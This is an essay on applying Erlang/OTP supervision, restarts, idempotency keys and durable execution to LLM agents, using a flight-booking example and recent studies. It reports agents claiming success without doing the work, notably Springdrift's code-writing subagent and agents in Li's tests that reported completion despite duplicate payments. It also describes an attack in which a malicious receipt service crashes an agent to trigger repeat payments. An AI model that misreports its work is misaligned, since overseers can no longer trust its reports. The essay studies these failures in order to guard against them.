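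#### Why a library cannot guarantee a kill

ANON normally lets an actor finish handling its current message before a kill takes effect. The researchers chose this because stopping halfway would discard the handler's local data, and every programmer would have to write handlers that could stop safely at any yield point. The delay could give Booking enough time to receive a ticket number and store it.

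Their guarantee that a handler, once begun, always completes holds only within the grace period, because by their own account the reaper aborts a child that outlasts it. If Booking is still waiting for a slow airline when the period ends, Tokio can end it in the middle of its handler. The shutdown time limit of an OTP supervisor works in much the same way.

A task that never yields creates the opposite problem. If Search enters an endless loop while reading a web page, it never finishes its current message, so it never processes the kill request. Tokio can't abort it either, because the loop contains no yield point. Erlang's runtime can stop such a loop in Erlang code because it controls the scheduler. A library running inside Tokio doesn't control the scheduler, and Uwejan and Dogdu conclude that no repair to the library can change this.

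The operating system can still end the whole program, but that also ends every other agent in it, without running their cleanup code. Ray gives each actor its own operating-system process, so the operating system can end one actor without ending the rest. These processes use more memory and start more slowly than tasks within a single program.

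## What a crash and a restart mean for an AI agent

In an essay discussed on Hacker News in February 2026, George Guimarães called agent orchestrators bad clones of Elixir. He and other programmers argue that agents suit Erlang's supervision because they run for a long time, hold state and often fail. Variant Systems' *Process-Based Concurrency* (2026) likewise describes new agent frameworks as reinventions of Erlang's isolated processes, messages and supervisors. *agents that self heal*, a page about the Elixir agent framework Jido, promises recovery without custom recovery code.

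In the forum thread *What years of production-grade concurrency teaches us about building AI agents* (ellieh, 2026), a developer who had built large OTP systems broadly agreed, and compared an agent's session to a telephone call with longer delays and less predictable behaviour. But the developer thought that how a runtime schedules processes matters less than people think, because many agents spend most of their time waiting for a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If waiting took 95% of the time, as in the developer's example, even an infinitely fast runtime would shorten the job by only 5%.

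That objection concerns Erlang's scheduler. An agent that mostly waits may still need a supervisor, because the provider may return an error or never reply. Supervision helps if the supervisor can detect the agent's failures and a restart can fix them.

### Failures that end no process

"Let it crash" relies on faults causing crashes, but agents often fail without crashing. agenKic-orKistrator's *Process Supervision*, a design note for a small orchestrator, lists failures that can leave the process running: an agent may stall silently, return malformed responses that corrupt other data, or use unlimited processor time in a reasoning loop.

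Suppose that Search, the subagent that looks for a flight to Lisbon, is a transient child of an OTP supervisor. It could fail in any of these ways:

| What goes wrong | What the process does | What the supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails on an unusual web page | Ends with an error | An exit signal with the error |
| The model provider never replies | Waits | Nothing |
| The model repeats the same search again and again | Keeps running and spending money | Nothing |
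| The model reports a flight that doesn't exist | Returns the flight and ends normally | An exit signal with the reason `normal` |

The supervisor would restart Search only in the first case. In the last, everything it can observe matches a successful search.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind in Claude Research, a system in which a lead agent assigns searches to subagents. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that users complained the system missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or used tools that failed. They found the causes only after adding tracing, which records each step an agent takes.

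A subagent can also report success without doing the work. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that runs on Erlang's virtual machine. Its main agent reviewed five tasks it had given to a subagent that writes and runs code. Four had come back as successes, but for those the subagent had run nothing and had only produced text, such as a promise to create and execute a program.

*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) analyzes 1,642 recorded runs for common causes of failure. According to *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), the study found problems in how the system was specified and designed, how well the agents were aligned with each other, and how the work was checked or ended. An agent can fail in any of these ways without crashing. Search might look for flights to the wrong city, Booking might ignore the date that Search passed on, or the orchestrator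 might declare the trip booked without checking for a ticket. Because these groups sort failures by cause, they don't show what share a supervisor would have detected.

### Turning silent failures into crashes

Assertions of the kind Armstrong recommended can turn more of these failures into crashes. A time limit on each model call exposes a provider that never replies. A limit on the number of calls stops an agent that keeps repeating itself, but it also stops one that needed one more call to finish. Springdrift, for example, allows its code-writing subagent ten turns of the loop and its research subagent eight.

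Heartbeats, regular messages that show a process is still responding, are less useful for detecting loops. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every agent sends one every ten seconds. If the heartbeats stop, the agent has probably stalled or lost its connection, but an agent that repeats a useless search can keep sending them.

Wrong results are the hardest to catch because a check needs something to compare them with. A program can check with the airline's system that the flight exists and goes to Lisbon on the right day. It could also have caught the idle code-writing subagent by checking whether the subagent had ever called the tool that runs code. But no simple test can establish that Search has found the best flight. A second model could judge the result, though it may make mistakes too.

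A check that catches wrong results may also reject right ones. Suppose that Search returns a wrong flight in 10% of runs, and a check rejects 80% of the wrong flights and 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 runs, the check rejects 80 of the 100 wrong flights and 45 of the 900 right ones, so 36% of its alarms are false. If a better model reduces wrong flights to 1%, the same check rejects 8 wrong flights and about 50 right ones, so 86% of its alarms are false. Repeating a search takes little effort, so the check may still be useful. But if each alarm ends the process, false alarms also count towards the supervisor's restart limit.

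Springdrift's safety gates evaluate inputs, tool calls and finished responses, and their decisions can depend on where the developer sets the limit for rejection. In a full evaluation, a gate rates each feature of a proposed action for its importance and for how far it departs from what the operator wants. It multiplies the two ratings for each feature, adds the products and divides by the largest possible total. In Brady's example, an e-mail containing internal web addresses and system details scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51. The e-mail subagent's gate blocks the message because it rejects anything scoring 0.50 or higher. Under the default limit of 0.55, it would have requested changes instead.

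Over the whole trial, the gates made 4,835 decisions. They rejected 1,208 actions and required changes to 594, together 37% of the total. Brady attributes this high share to active development, including adjustments to the limits, and does not estimate how many of these decisions were wrong.

In April 2026, a bug made Springdrift's output gate wrongly reject every response, including one-word acknowledgements, so Springdrift could deliver nothing for several hours. The gate applied its faulty rules without crashing, so nothing triggered a supervisor restart, and the operator had to find and fix the bug. If each rejection had ended the agent's process, the supervisor would have kept restarting the process until it reached the restart limit, without fixing the gate.

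### What a restart restores

After a supervisor detects a failure, the replacement agent can start from an empty context, a checkpoint or the full transcript. An empty context contains only the original instructions. A checkpoint contains selected results that the program saved earlier, such as at the end of each step. The full transcript contains the whole conversation up to the failure, including the model's replies and tool results.

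| Starting point | Work the new agent repeats | What it inherits from the failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | All of it | Nothing |
| Checkpoint | Everything since the checkpoint | The saved results, including any wrong ones |
| Full transcript | At most the unfinished step | Everything, including mistakes and abandoned plans |

OTP provides the first of these unless the developer writes code for another. For this reason, manhvu, a developer on the Elixir forum who has worked with long-lived sessions, would keep important state outside the process.

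In March 2026, Springdrift's main agent noticed that the previous day's detailed records had disappeared, although 20 summaries of its work had survived. It suggested that the system had kept the missing records only in memory and lost them in a restart. The finding led to changes that stored such records permanently.

An empty context helps when the conversation has become part of the problem. Pan's *Your Agent Needs a Supervisor, Not a Retry Loop* describes an agent that fails at step seven of twelve. Its record contains three failed tool calls, a partly processed error message and a plan the model has abandoned. Pan writes that "a retry is a bet that the world changed", but here only the record needs to change, and a retry gives it back to the model unchanged.

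The same restart can remove facts the agent needs. Suppose the orchestrator sent Search a message halfway through the job that the traveller cannot land before noon. A supervisor would start the new Search with only the original trip details, so Search might return a morning flight that passes every check on date and destination. An agent that restarted at step one would also have to repeat six completed steps.

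Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the facts and discarding the conversation. Pan's clean restart gives the new agent the original task and the lasting facts, without the failed attempts. Zhu's restart also begins from the last accepted checkpoint, but adds outside evidence of the error and narrows the task. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026) proposes keeping the history of failures in a separate context for diagnosis, so it cannot distort the agent's later work.

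Someone still has to choose which facts to keep, and a wrong fact can survive every restart. Springdrift gives each stored fact a confidence score that halves every 30 days by default, so a mistake recorded at 0.8 still has a score of 0.4 a month later. When two stored facts conflict, the system keeps the one with the higher score, which means a wrong fact recorded with high confidence can displace a correct one recorded with less.

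A restarted agent plausibly benefits from a clean context, but Pan, Zhu and Hu argue for this without measuring it. Zhu cites 2024 research showing that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That research predates current models and concerns self-correction rather than restarts.

When the conversation is sound, the full transcript is usually the best starting point for a restarted agent. A power failure at step seven gives no reason to distrust the first six steps. Planned updates can also interrupt sound work. When Anthropic updated Claude Research, some agents were in the middle of long tasks. According to Ge and colleagues, the developers ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic over gradually so that these agents could continue.

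### Why a second attempt may succeed

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state. A language model, however, calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually picks at random among the more likely ones. Two agents with identical instructions may therefore search different websites or interpret a page differently. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely text. At zero it always picks the most likely, so a restart with an identical context tends to produce much the same reply.

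Because of this randomness, some reasoning errors behave like what Gray called Heisenbugs and often disappear on a second attempt. Others behave like what he called Bohrbugs and return every time, for example because the instructions are ambiguous or the agent lacks a tool it needs.

A simple model shows how much restarts can achieve with both kinds. Let *b* be the share of tasks that fail on every attempt, and let *p* be the chance that any other task fails on a single attempt. If attempts are independent and the supervisor detects every failure, the share still unfinished after *r* restarts is

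*b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*^(*r* + 1)

Suppose *b* is 10% and *p* is 30%. Of 1,000 tasks, 370 fail at first. Restarting each failed task once reduces the number of failures to 181, a second restart reduces it to about 124, and a third to about 107. Further restarts gain little, because 100 of the remaining tasks will fail however often the supervisor repeats them.

Those tasks need to be attempted differently. After Springdrift's code-writing subagent had failed repeatedly, the main agent gave it more precise requirements, which an OTP supervisor could not have done. The main agent reported that the next attempt succeeded, but this is one episode, and the same agent had changed the instructions.

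### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

An orchestrator's model can read the error and respond to its meaning. If an airline has no flights on Friday, the orchestrator can ask the traveller about Saturday, whereas a supervisor with fixed rules can only restart the Friday search.

Hu surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used a loop in which the model chooses each next step. After a failure, the model decides whether to retry, skip the step or make a new plan, and the basic design doesn't limit the number of attempts. The model may also revise the plan without leaving a clear record of the old one, which makes the failure harder to investigate.

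Hu proposes a fixed order of recovery. The program first retries the failed step, then repairs part of the plan, and makes a new plan only if both fail. In Hu's example of fixing a software bug, a model-directed loop takes 11 turns, while the structured design takes six rounds because it runs independent steps at the same time. Hu has not implemented the design, and the example assumes ideal conditions, including that the planner correctly identifies which steps depend on one another.

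A developer can also combine the two approaches within OTP by making the subagents temporary. The orchestrator's model would decide what to change before requesting a replacement, and ordinary code would count the requests and reject a fourth. The count must be stored outside the model's context, because a clean restart of the orchestrator would otherwise reset it.

This arrangement does not cover a failure of the orchestrator itself. Pan argues that a failed component cannot decide how it recovers. A model whose reasoning has led to a bad plan may keep following it, and a crashed orchestrator process cannot decide anything. Fixed rules handle both cases better, provided that a check can detect the bad plan.

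### Two systems that supervise agents

Springdrift is the more extensive trial of Erlang-style supervision. Brady ran one instance for a single operator over 23 days in 2026, 19 of them operating days. The program contains about 62,000 lines of Gleam, which runs on Erlang's virtual machine. Brady reports that supervision handled 714 model-call timeouts, about 38 per operating day, and several subagent crashes without anyone stepping in.

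The 714 timeouts may not all have led to restarts. In Gleam, a function that may fail returns its error as an ordinary value, which the calling code has to handle, so a timeout need not end a process or involve a supervisor. Brady does not report how many timeouts led to a restart or how many of the interrupted tasks eventually succeeded.

Springdrift's log contains 494 entries about its work, which it classed as 383 successes, 97 partial successes and 14 failures. These are self-assessments, and the code-writing subagent's false reports are a reason to treat them cautiously. Brady presents the trial as an illustration of the design rather than proof that it works in general.

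Brady made six of the seven specialist subagents permanent, so a supervisor restarts them however they end. This makes sense for subagents that wait for requests. The six handle planning, project management, research, coding, writing and e-mail. The seventh, which examines the system's past activity, is transient.

Restarting the e-mail subagent is less obviously safe if it crashed while sending a message. Brady mentions a loop in which faulty duplicate detection fed e-mail back into the system, but does not discuss whether a restart could send the same message twice.

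Wactorz supervises a different kind of agent, a Python program that a language model writes in response to a request, such as to turn on a lamp when a camera detects a person. The program can run for months. When an agent crashes, the supervisor restarts only that agent and reloads its saved state. The restart runs ordinary code, so the randomness of a language model often doesn't affect the second attempt.

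In their demonstration, Kasnesis and colleagues asked for an agent that counted the people detected and divided the count by zero once it reached ten. The program raised an error three times in four seconds. Restarting it with its saved count would have produced the same error at once, and restarting it from zero would only have delayed the error until the count reached ten again. Wactorz instead sent the code and the error to the language model, which removed the division. The count then continued through 10, 11 and 12.

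The repair kept the agent running but went against the user's request for the division. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that a repair "restores liveness, not intent", and leave the operator to judge whether the new code still does what the user wanted. The demonstration, which included moving the agent to another computer, took under four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage. They ran one scenario once and have not measured how often such repairs succeed.

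### Longer delays or a person's decision

Wactorz doesn't restart an agent whose code fails to compile, because the same code will fail again. It reports the problem to the user instead. When an agent crashes repeatedly for other reasons, Wactorz keeps restarting it but waits longer each time, from minutes at first to as long as an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues chose this because outages usually end, and if the restarts stopped, the agent would stay down until someone noticed.

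This is a reasonable choice for an agent that watches a door sensor, because the agent resumes within about an hour when the sensor comes back after a night's outage. If the fault is permanent, an hourly restart means about 24 attempts a day until someone intervenes. Those attempts cost little if each fails immediately, but much more if the agent makes many model calls before it fails.

Zhu's proposal of August 2026 sets a limit on restarts and then passes the problem to a higher level. It first sorts errors into three classes. A temporary error, such as a tool timeout, allows another attempt. An error that will recur, such as a missing permission, stops the task and is escalated immediately. A fault that affects several groups of agents halts work more widely.

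An agent that keeps failing reaches the limit of *N* restarts within a period *T*. The problem then goes to the specialist agent that leads the work, then to a reviewing agent, and finally to a person. Each report must include a claim about what happened, the evidence, a level of confidence and the cost so far. Zhu's reviewers would get much more information than the `shutdown` from an OTP supervisor provides.

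Zhu's prototype sets *N* to 3, though Zhu does not offer this as a general rule. With the invented failure rates above, three restarts would leave about 107 of 1,000 tasks for review, and the program would use 300 restarts on the 100 tasks that could never succeed. Sorting errors correctly at the start would avoid most of those 300 restarts. But a missing permission and a brief outage may both appear to the agent as a refused connection. If the program mistakes one for the other, it will either repeat a hopeless task or send a person a problem that would have gone away on its own.

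Zhu has tested the prototype only on small samples and claims no advantage over other systems. When no human reviewer is available, Zhu would allow only reversible work approved in advance, and would queue or stop anything riskier. A traveller whose booking failed at midnight might have to wait until morning for a decision, and the flight could be full by then.

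## Restarting an agent that has already acted on the outside world

A restart can clear or restore an agent's memory, but it can't undo a payment. The new Booking process may or may not be able to find out that the old one already paid, depending on when the old one crashed and what it had recorded by then.

### Three crash points

Suppose that the flight to Lisbon costs €240. Booking sends the airline a payment request, the airline charges the card and replies with a ticket number, and Booking records the number in a database that outlives the process. It could crash at three points:

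1. before the request leaves the machine
2. after the airline has accepted the payment, but before Booking has recorded the result
3. after Booking has recorded the result

The table shows what a new Booking does if the old one kept no log, logged only the result, or also logged its intention to pay before sending the request.

| Crash point | No log | Result logged after the payment | Intention logged before the payment, result after it |
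|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | Pays: one payment in all | Finds no entry and pays: one payment | Finds an intention without a result: outcome unknown |
| After acceptance, before recording | Pays again: two payments | Finds no entry and pays again: two payments | Finds an intention without a result: outcome unknown |
| After recording | Pays again: two payments | Finds the result and doesn't pay: one payment | Finds the result and doesn't pay: one payment |

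A log of results preserves the ticket number at the third point, but it doesn't help at the second because the log is still empty, as it is at the first.

Logging the intention first doesn't separate the first two points either, and it seems to make the first one worse, since a restart there would have been harmless. But when a new Booking finds an intention without a result, it can tell that money may have moved and check before it pays. If it finds no intention, it can pay at once, provided that Booking never sends a request before the intention is safely on disk.

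The outcome is unknown at the second point because only the airline's records show whether it charged the card. Booking would face the same problem if it survived but its request timed out. The timeout looks the same whether the request was lost, the reply was lost, or the request is still waiting in a queue.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't help, a point *Safe to Resume?* (2026) makes about checkpoints. If an agent pays and then saves its checkpoint, a crash between the two steps may lead it to pay again. If it first saves a checkpoint that marks the payment as made, a crash before it pays may lead it to skip the payment. Booking's database and the airline's are separate, so neither order can make them change at the same instant.

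### At most once or at least once

When a system doesn't know whether an action happened, it has to risk either omitting the action or repeating it. With at-most-once execution, the system never repeats an action that may already have happened, so the action may not happen at all. The alternative is at-least-once execution, which repeats the action until the system receives a confirmation and may therefore perform it more than once.

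Choosing an OTP restart type implicitly chooses between at-most-once and at-least-once execution. A `temporary` Booking is an at-most-once design, and a crash at the first point leaves the traveller without a ticket. A `transient` Booking keeps trying up to the restart limit, which is close to at-least-once. Neither is right for every action. A second check-in reminder is a small nuisance, but a missing one may cause the traveller to miss the flight. A second payment, however, usually does more harm than a payment that a person has to complete an hour later.

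At-least-once execution is most expensive when the fault recurs after each payment. Suppose the airline's confirmation contains a character that Booking's code can't read. Booking then pays and crashes on every attempt, so *R* restarts produce *R* + 1 payments. With a limit of three restarts, the traveller pays €960 for a €240 flight. If the crashes are too far apart to exceed the limit, the payments continue until the card is declined or someone intervenes.

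An occasional fault does damage too. Let *q* be the chance that Booking crashes after paying, independently on each attempt. With at most *R* restarts, the average number of payments for one booking is

1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^*R*

If *q* is 30% and *R* is 3, the average is 1.417. Of 1,000 bookings, about 992 would end with a recorded ticket, but the airline would also have taken 417 payments too many. An operator who looked only at the supervisor's results would not see the extra payments.

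Someone can also cause the crash on purpose. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. After the transfer, the agent calls a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply and crashes the agent. The agent framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. Bob can repeat this for as long as the framework keeps restoring the agent.

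### Checking before paying again

The natural remedy is for a new Booking to ask the airline whether a booking exists, and to pay only if it doesn't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well models do this. It gave agents tasks, such as charging several customers for an invoice, on six simulated services that included billing, mail and software deployment. The test program made selected requests fail in controlled ways and kept its own record of what each service had done. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs.

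When a service had carried out a request but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. The two weaker models repeated it in 18%. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could have resolved.

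The strong models did far worse when the request was merely slow. When it took effect 90 seconds after they sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked for the effect, found none, and sent a second request before the first took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still produced a duplicate.

Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this. Suppose Booking's request has timed out. In one case, the request is lost, and Booking can finish its task only by sending another. In the other, the request is in a queue, and the airline will carry it out later. Until then, every check gives Booking the same answer in both cases, so if it would pay again in the first case, it will also pay again in the second. If Booking always finishes within *T* seconds in the first case, and the airline's list of bookings lags by λ seconds,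 any queuing delay longer than *T* + λ leads to two payments.

The only solution the proof allows is a known limit on the delay. If the airline guaranteed that a request takes effect within 90 seconds or never, and its list lagged by at most 120 seconds, Booking could check 210 seconds after sending the request and trust the answer. Few services publish such a limit. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, assuming a limit of 120 seconds raised the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 39% to 99%. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour achieved only 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

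An out-of-date answer about whether an action went through can be worse than no answer. The strong models duplicated actions less often on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on those that did (28% to 31%), because without a check they usually asked a person. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An orchestrator therefore can't rely on Booking's report to find a double payment.

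Unlike a restarted Booking with no log, Li's agents had a reason to check what had happened, because their processes survived the fault and the model had received the timeout. Without that reason, Booking is closer to a program that repeats failed calls automatically. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested a program of this kind in *UndoBench*, on 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services.

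Each task was run once with a fault and once without, and recovery was measured only on tasks that the agent could complete without a fault. The program repeated a failed call up to three times. With two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, it recovered in 78% of runs when the fault occurred before the outside change, but in only 21% when the change had gone through and the reply was lost. In the latter case, 58% of all runs left a duplicate. The gap between the two recovery rates is large even at the low end of its 95% interval, which runs from 28 to 85 percentage points. The interval is wide because there were only 12 workflows.

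Li saw the same pattern after adding automatic retries underneath the model. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model could check anything. An automatic restart may therefore repeat a payment even if the agent itself is careful.

Counting duplicates can overrate a careless agent, because a blind retry creates no duplicate if the first request never arrived. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores an unjustified retry as a mistake even if no duplicate followed.

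### Idempotency keys

Payment providers offer a better remedy than checking: the idempotency key, a piece of text that the client attaches to a request to identify it. The provider stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. Booking can then repeat a request with the same key until it gets an answer, and the provider will charge the card only once.

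The provider has to store the key and make the change together, or a crash between the two steps would leave one without the other. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that puts both in one database transaction. If the transaction succeeds, a repeated request gets the original receipt. If it fails, the database removes the key along with the change, so a repeated request can run normally. A repeated request that arrives while the first is still running waits for it to finish.

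A key protects a request only under the provider's conditions. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's related documentation give these rules:

- All `POST` requests, the kind that create a charge, accept a key. It can have up to 255 characters.
- If a key comes back with different parameters from the original request, Stripe returns an error.
- Stripe saves a result only once it has begun to execute the request. If the request fails validation, or conflicts with another that is running at the same moment, the client can try again.
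- Keys can disappear from the system once they are at least 24 hours old. After that, Stripe treats a request with the same key as new.

The last rule puts a deadline on restarts. If Booking crashes on Friday evening and a person restarts it on Monday, the key may no longer prevent a second charge. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a much shorter window of 30 minutes, which is long enough for a supervisor that restarts a child within seconds but too short when a failure waits overnight for someone's decision. Booking should therefore log when it first sends each request, and check with the provider before repeating one whose key may have expired.

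An idempotency key prevents a recurring fault from causing repeated charges, as long as the retries arrive while the airline still stores the key. If the Booking agent crashes after every payment and restarts three times, the airline receives four requests but charges €240 only once. Booking still crashes each time, so someone has to fix the code that reads the confirmation.

Li compared services that mostly lacked keys with versions that accepted them on every action that was unsafe to repeat. Four models attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall and from 61% to 9% for slow requests. Keys also helped when the network delivered a single request twice, reducing duplicates from 74% to 7%. No restart rule can prevent those duplicates, because Booking receives no error.

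Sah and colleagues got a similar result for lost replies. Agents recovered in 33% of runs when only some services recognised the keys. When every service did, recovery rose to 97% and there were no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

Both studies used simulated services that followed the rules perfectly, so they show what keys can achieve rather than what today's providers offer. A key also covers only one request. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows partway through a multi-step change, and keys on the individual calls recovered none of them. In one workflow, Git had left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. Booking an outbound and a return flight presents the same problem, because a key for each payment doesn't determine what to do when the airline has sold only one of the two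 seats.

### One key for each step of the task

A new Booking has to send the same key as the old one. If the language model generates a random key for each payment, a restarted model will generate a different one, and the provider will accept the request as new.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. They ran the coding assistant Claude Code on the model Qwen3-32B and restored it to a checkpoint just before the transfer. In all ten trials, the restored agent wrote a new reference and the bank paid twice, which never happened in ten trials without a restore. Ten trials are few, but the new reference clearly explains the double payment. Turning off the model's randomness would not reliably prevent this. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which rounding differences on graphics processors changed a model's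 output even at temperature zero.

One alternative is to calculate the key from the request. Sah and colleagues calculated it from the task, the tool's name and its inputs, so an identical call got an identical key even after the client had restarted. But a restarted model may write "1 adult" where the old one wrote "one adult", which gives a new key and a second ticket. Also, if the traveller wants two identical tickets, both requests get the same key and the airline issues only one.

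It is safer for the program to give each step of the task its own key before the model writes the request. Booking's log entry could look like this:

```
trip:     81
step:     pay-outbound
key:      trip-81-pay-outbound
request:  charge 240 EUR, Lisbon, one adult
sent:     14:05:10
status:   pending
```

The entry includes the complete request because the key alone isn't enough. Suppose the fare rises to €255 during the restart and the new model tries to pay that price. With a new key, the traveller would pay €495 for two tickets. With the old key, a provider that follows Stripe's rules would return an error because the amount has changed. The error prevents a second charge but doesn't produce a ticket number. Booking has to resend the logged request word for word to get one. It should treat the new fare as a new step with a new key only after it has established that the first payment failed.

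The software around the model should also stop it from changing the key. In Li's tests with slow requests, agents repeated a request under its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent generated a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. Li recommends that the software fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies.

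### Durable execution

Writing such a log by hand for every step is tedious and easy to get wrong. A durable execution engine, such as Temporal, automates much of this by storing the result of each completed step. After a crash, it runs the program again from the beginning but supplies the stored results instead of repeating completed steps, so the program soon returns to the point where it crashed. The code between steps must follow the same path each time, so anything that could differ, such as a random number, must be recorded too.

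In an agent, the calls to the model are among the things that could differ. If the engine treats each one as a step, Booking's payment proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the payment request, and the engine records it.
2. The engine sends the request to the airline.
3. The airline charges the card and replies.
4. The engine records the ticket number.

If Booking crashes after the engine has recorded the ticket number, the replay supplies that number and the card isn't charged again. If it crashes after the airline has charged the card but before the engine has recorded the ticket number, the engine has a request with no result and normally sends it again, so the airline may charge the card twice. The engine can safely repeat its own steps, but it can't control the airline's database, so an external call that it hasn't recorded as finished is still at-least-once.

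Replay makes keys more reliable because the engine has the request on record, so the model doesn't write it again. The second request is therefore identical to the first, including the key.

Zheng and colleagues object that durable execution engines rely on programs behaving identically on every run, which agents do not do. Hu makes a similar point about workflow software in general, which usually treats a retry as a repeat of the same operation. The objection is strongest when a person or a framework rewinds the agent to a point before the model wrote its request, because the model then writes a new request and the record of the old one no longer helps. The objection is weaker when the engine replays the model's recorded reply.

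Many agent toolkits offer checkpoints without these safeguards. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found reports of problems with side effects in all of them. Users of LangGraph, a widely used toolkit that saves an agent's progress so that it can resume, had reported tools running again on resumption. CrewAI users had reported repeated e-mails, and users of the automation tool n8n had reported repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey collected complaints, so it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

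Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call had the same purpose as a logged one, the agent would get the old result back. If the two differed, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block the new call until someone approved it as a separate branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built this yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

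### A log, a key and a check together

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests what each safeguard contributes by deliberately crashing an agent's software. The full version of the software logs an intention before it acts, attaches a stable key, and, after a crash, queries the target system to find out what happened. Xu collected 96 model responses for 24 invented cases, such as updating a support ticket, and fed them to several versions of the software. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with crashes both before the outside change and between the change and its final log entry.

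In 200 trials that involved a crash after the change or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action. Three simpler versions, which had neither keys nor a log of intentions, each repeated an action in 117 of those trials. They would have repeated actions more often, but one of the three operations tested moved a case to a new status only if the case still had the expected old one. The first attempt had already changed the status, so the target rejected the second. Booking could use the same check where an airline supports it, by asking to confirm a seat only if its status is still "held".

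When Xu removed the log but kept the keys, no actions were repeated, but the software recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300. When Xu kept the log and the keys but removed the check after the crash, again no action happened twice, but all 100 crashes after the change ended with the outcome unknown. In that situation, the traveller has been charged once and still has no ticket number. The keys prevent a second payment, but the software needs another way to find the result of the first.

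These safeguards slow the software down. On Linux the full version handled about 42 actions a second, and the simplest one 319. The delay will make little difference to an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. A bigger drawback is that the full version doesn't report an action as finished until it has saved the evidence. When Xu made that step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

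Xu's figures come from many repetitions of a small set of cases on a target system built for the test. The trials also reused the same model responses, so a restarted agent always sent the same request. It could not send a changed reference number, which is what defeated the bank's protection in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

### Jido's claim about consistent state

The design of the Elixir framework Jido seems to avoid these difficulties. Its `cmd/2` function calculates the agent's next state and returns a list of directives, which describe actions for the runtime to carry out afterwards. The function itself does not act on the outside world. According to Jido, if a process crashes after `cmd/2` but before the runtime carries out the directives, "the agent state is still consistent", and work continues once the supervisor restarts the process.

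The claim is correct for the interval it names, which corresponds to the first crash point, because no payment has left the machine. However, on the same page, the supervisor restarts a crashed agent with "a fresh state". That state is free of contradictions but also lacks the directive to pay, so the work continues only if something outside the process issues the command again.

If the crash comes after the directive has run, the claim no longer applies. The new Booking's state is consistent but shows no payment, even though the airline has already received €240. Saving the state from `cmd/2` would not solve this. If that state already lists the flight as paid and the process crashes before the directive runs, the restored agent will skip a payment that was never made.

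*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into epistemic state, which is its context and beliefs, and world state, which is the changes it has made outside itself. A program can always return to an earlier epistemic state by cutting the context short, but whether it can restore the world depends on what the agent did. Jido's guarantee concerns epistemic state, so it doesn't cover a double payment, which changes the world state. Few systems deal with world state at all. In its survey of long-running agents, *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability, and the rollback of outside effects rarer still.

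### Transactions for tool calls

Researchers have applied transactions, Gray's solution for half-finished work, to agents' tool calls. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's changes in a transaction and discards them if the run fails. In 15 trials, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, but those trials measured changes to files. Cordon cannot roll back changes to an airline's records.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole run, which commits only if the result meets the task's conditions and otherwise has to be undone or compensated for. A compensating action offsets an earlier action, as a refund offsets a payment. After a failure, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks up a compensating action for each logged tool call, but it treats a tool that has none as having no side effects, which would be wrong for Mail.

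An old Booking worker may also still be running after a lost connection has made it look dead. To block its requests, each new Booking worker can get a higher number, and the service can refuse any request with a lower number than the highest it has seen.

### Which agents to restart automatically

A supervisor makes no checks before it restarts a process, so automatic restart suits only a process whose every action is safe to repeat. The restart type applies to the whole process, so one that both searches for flights and pays for them must have the restart type that suits payment. This is a good reason to keep Search and Booking separate. Springdrift's e-mail subagent is permanent, so it needs some protection against sending a message twice.

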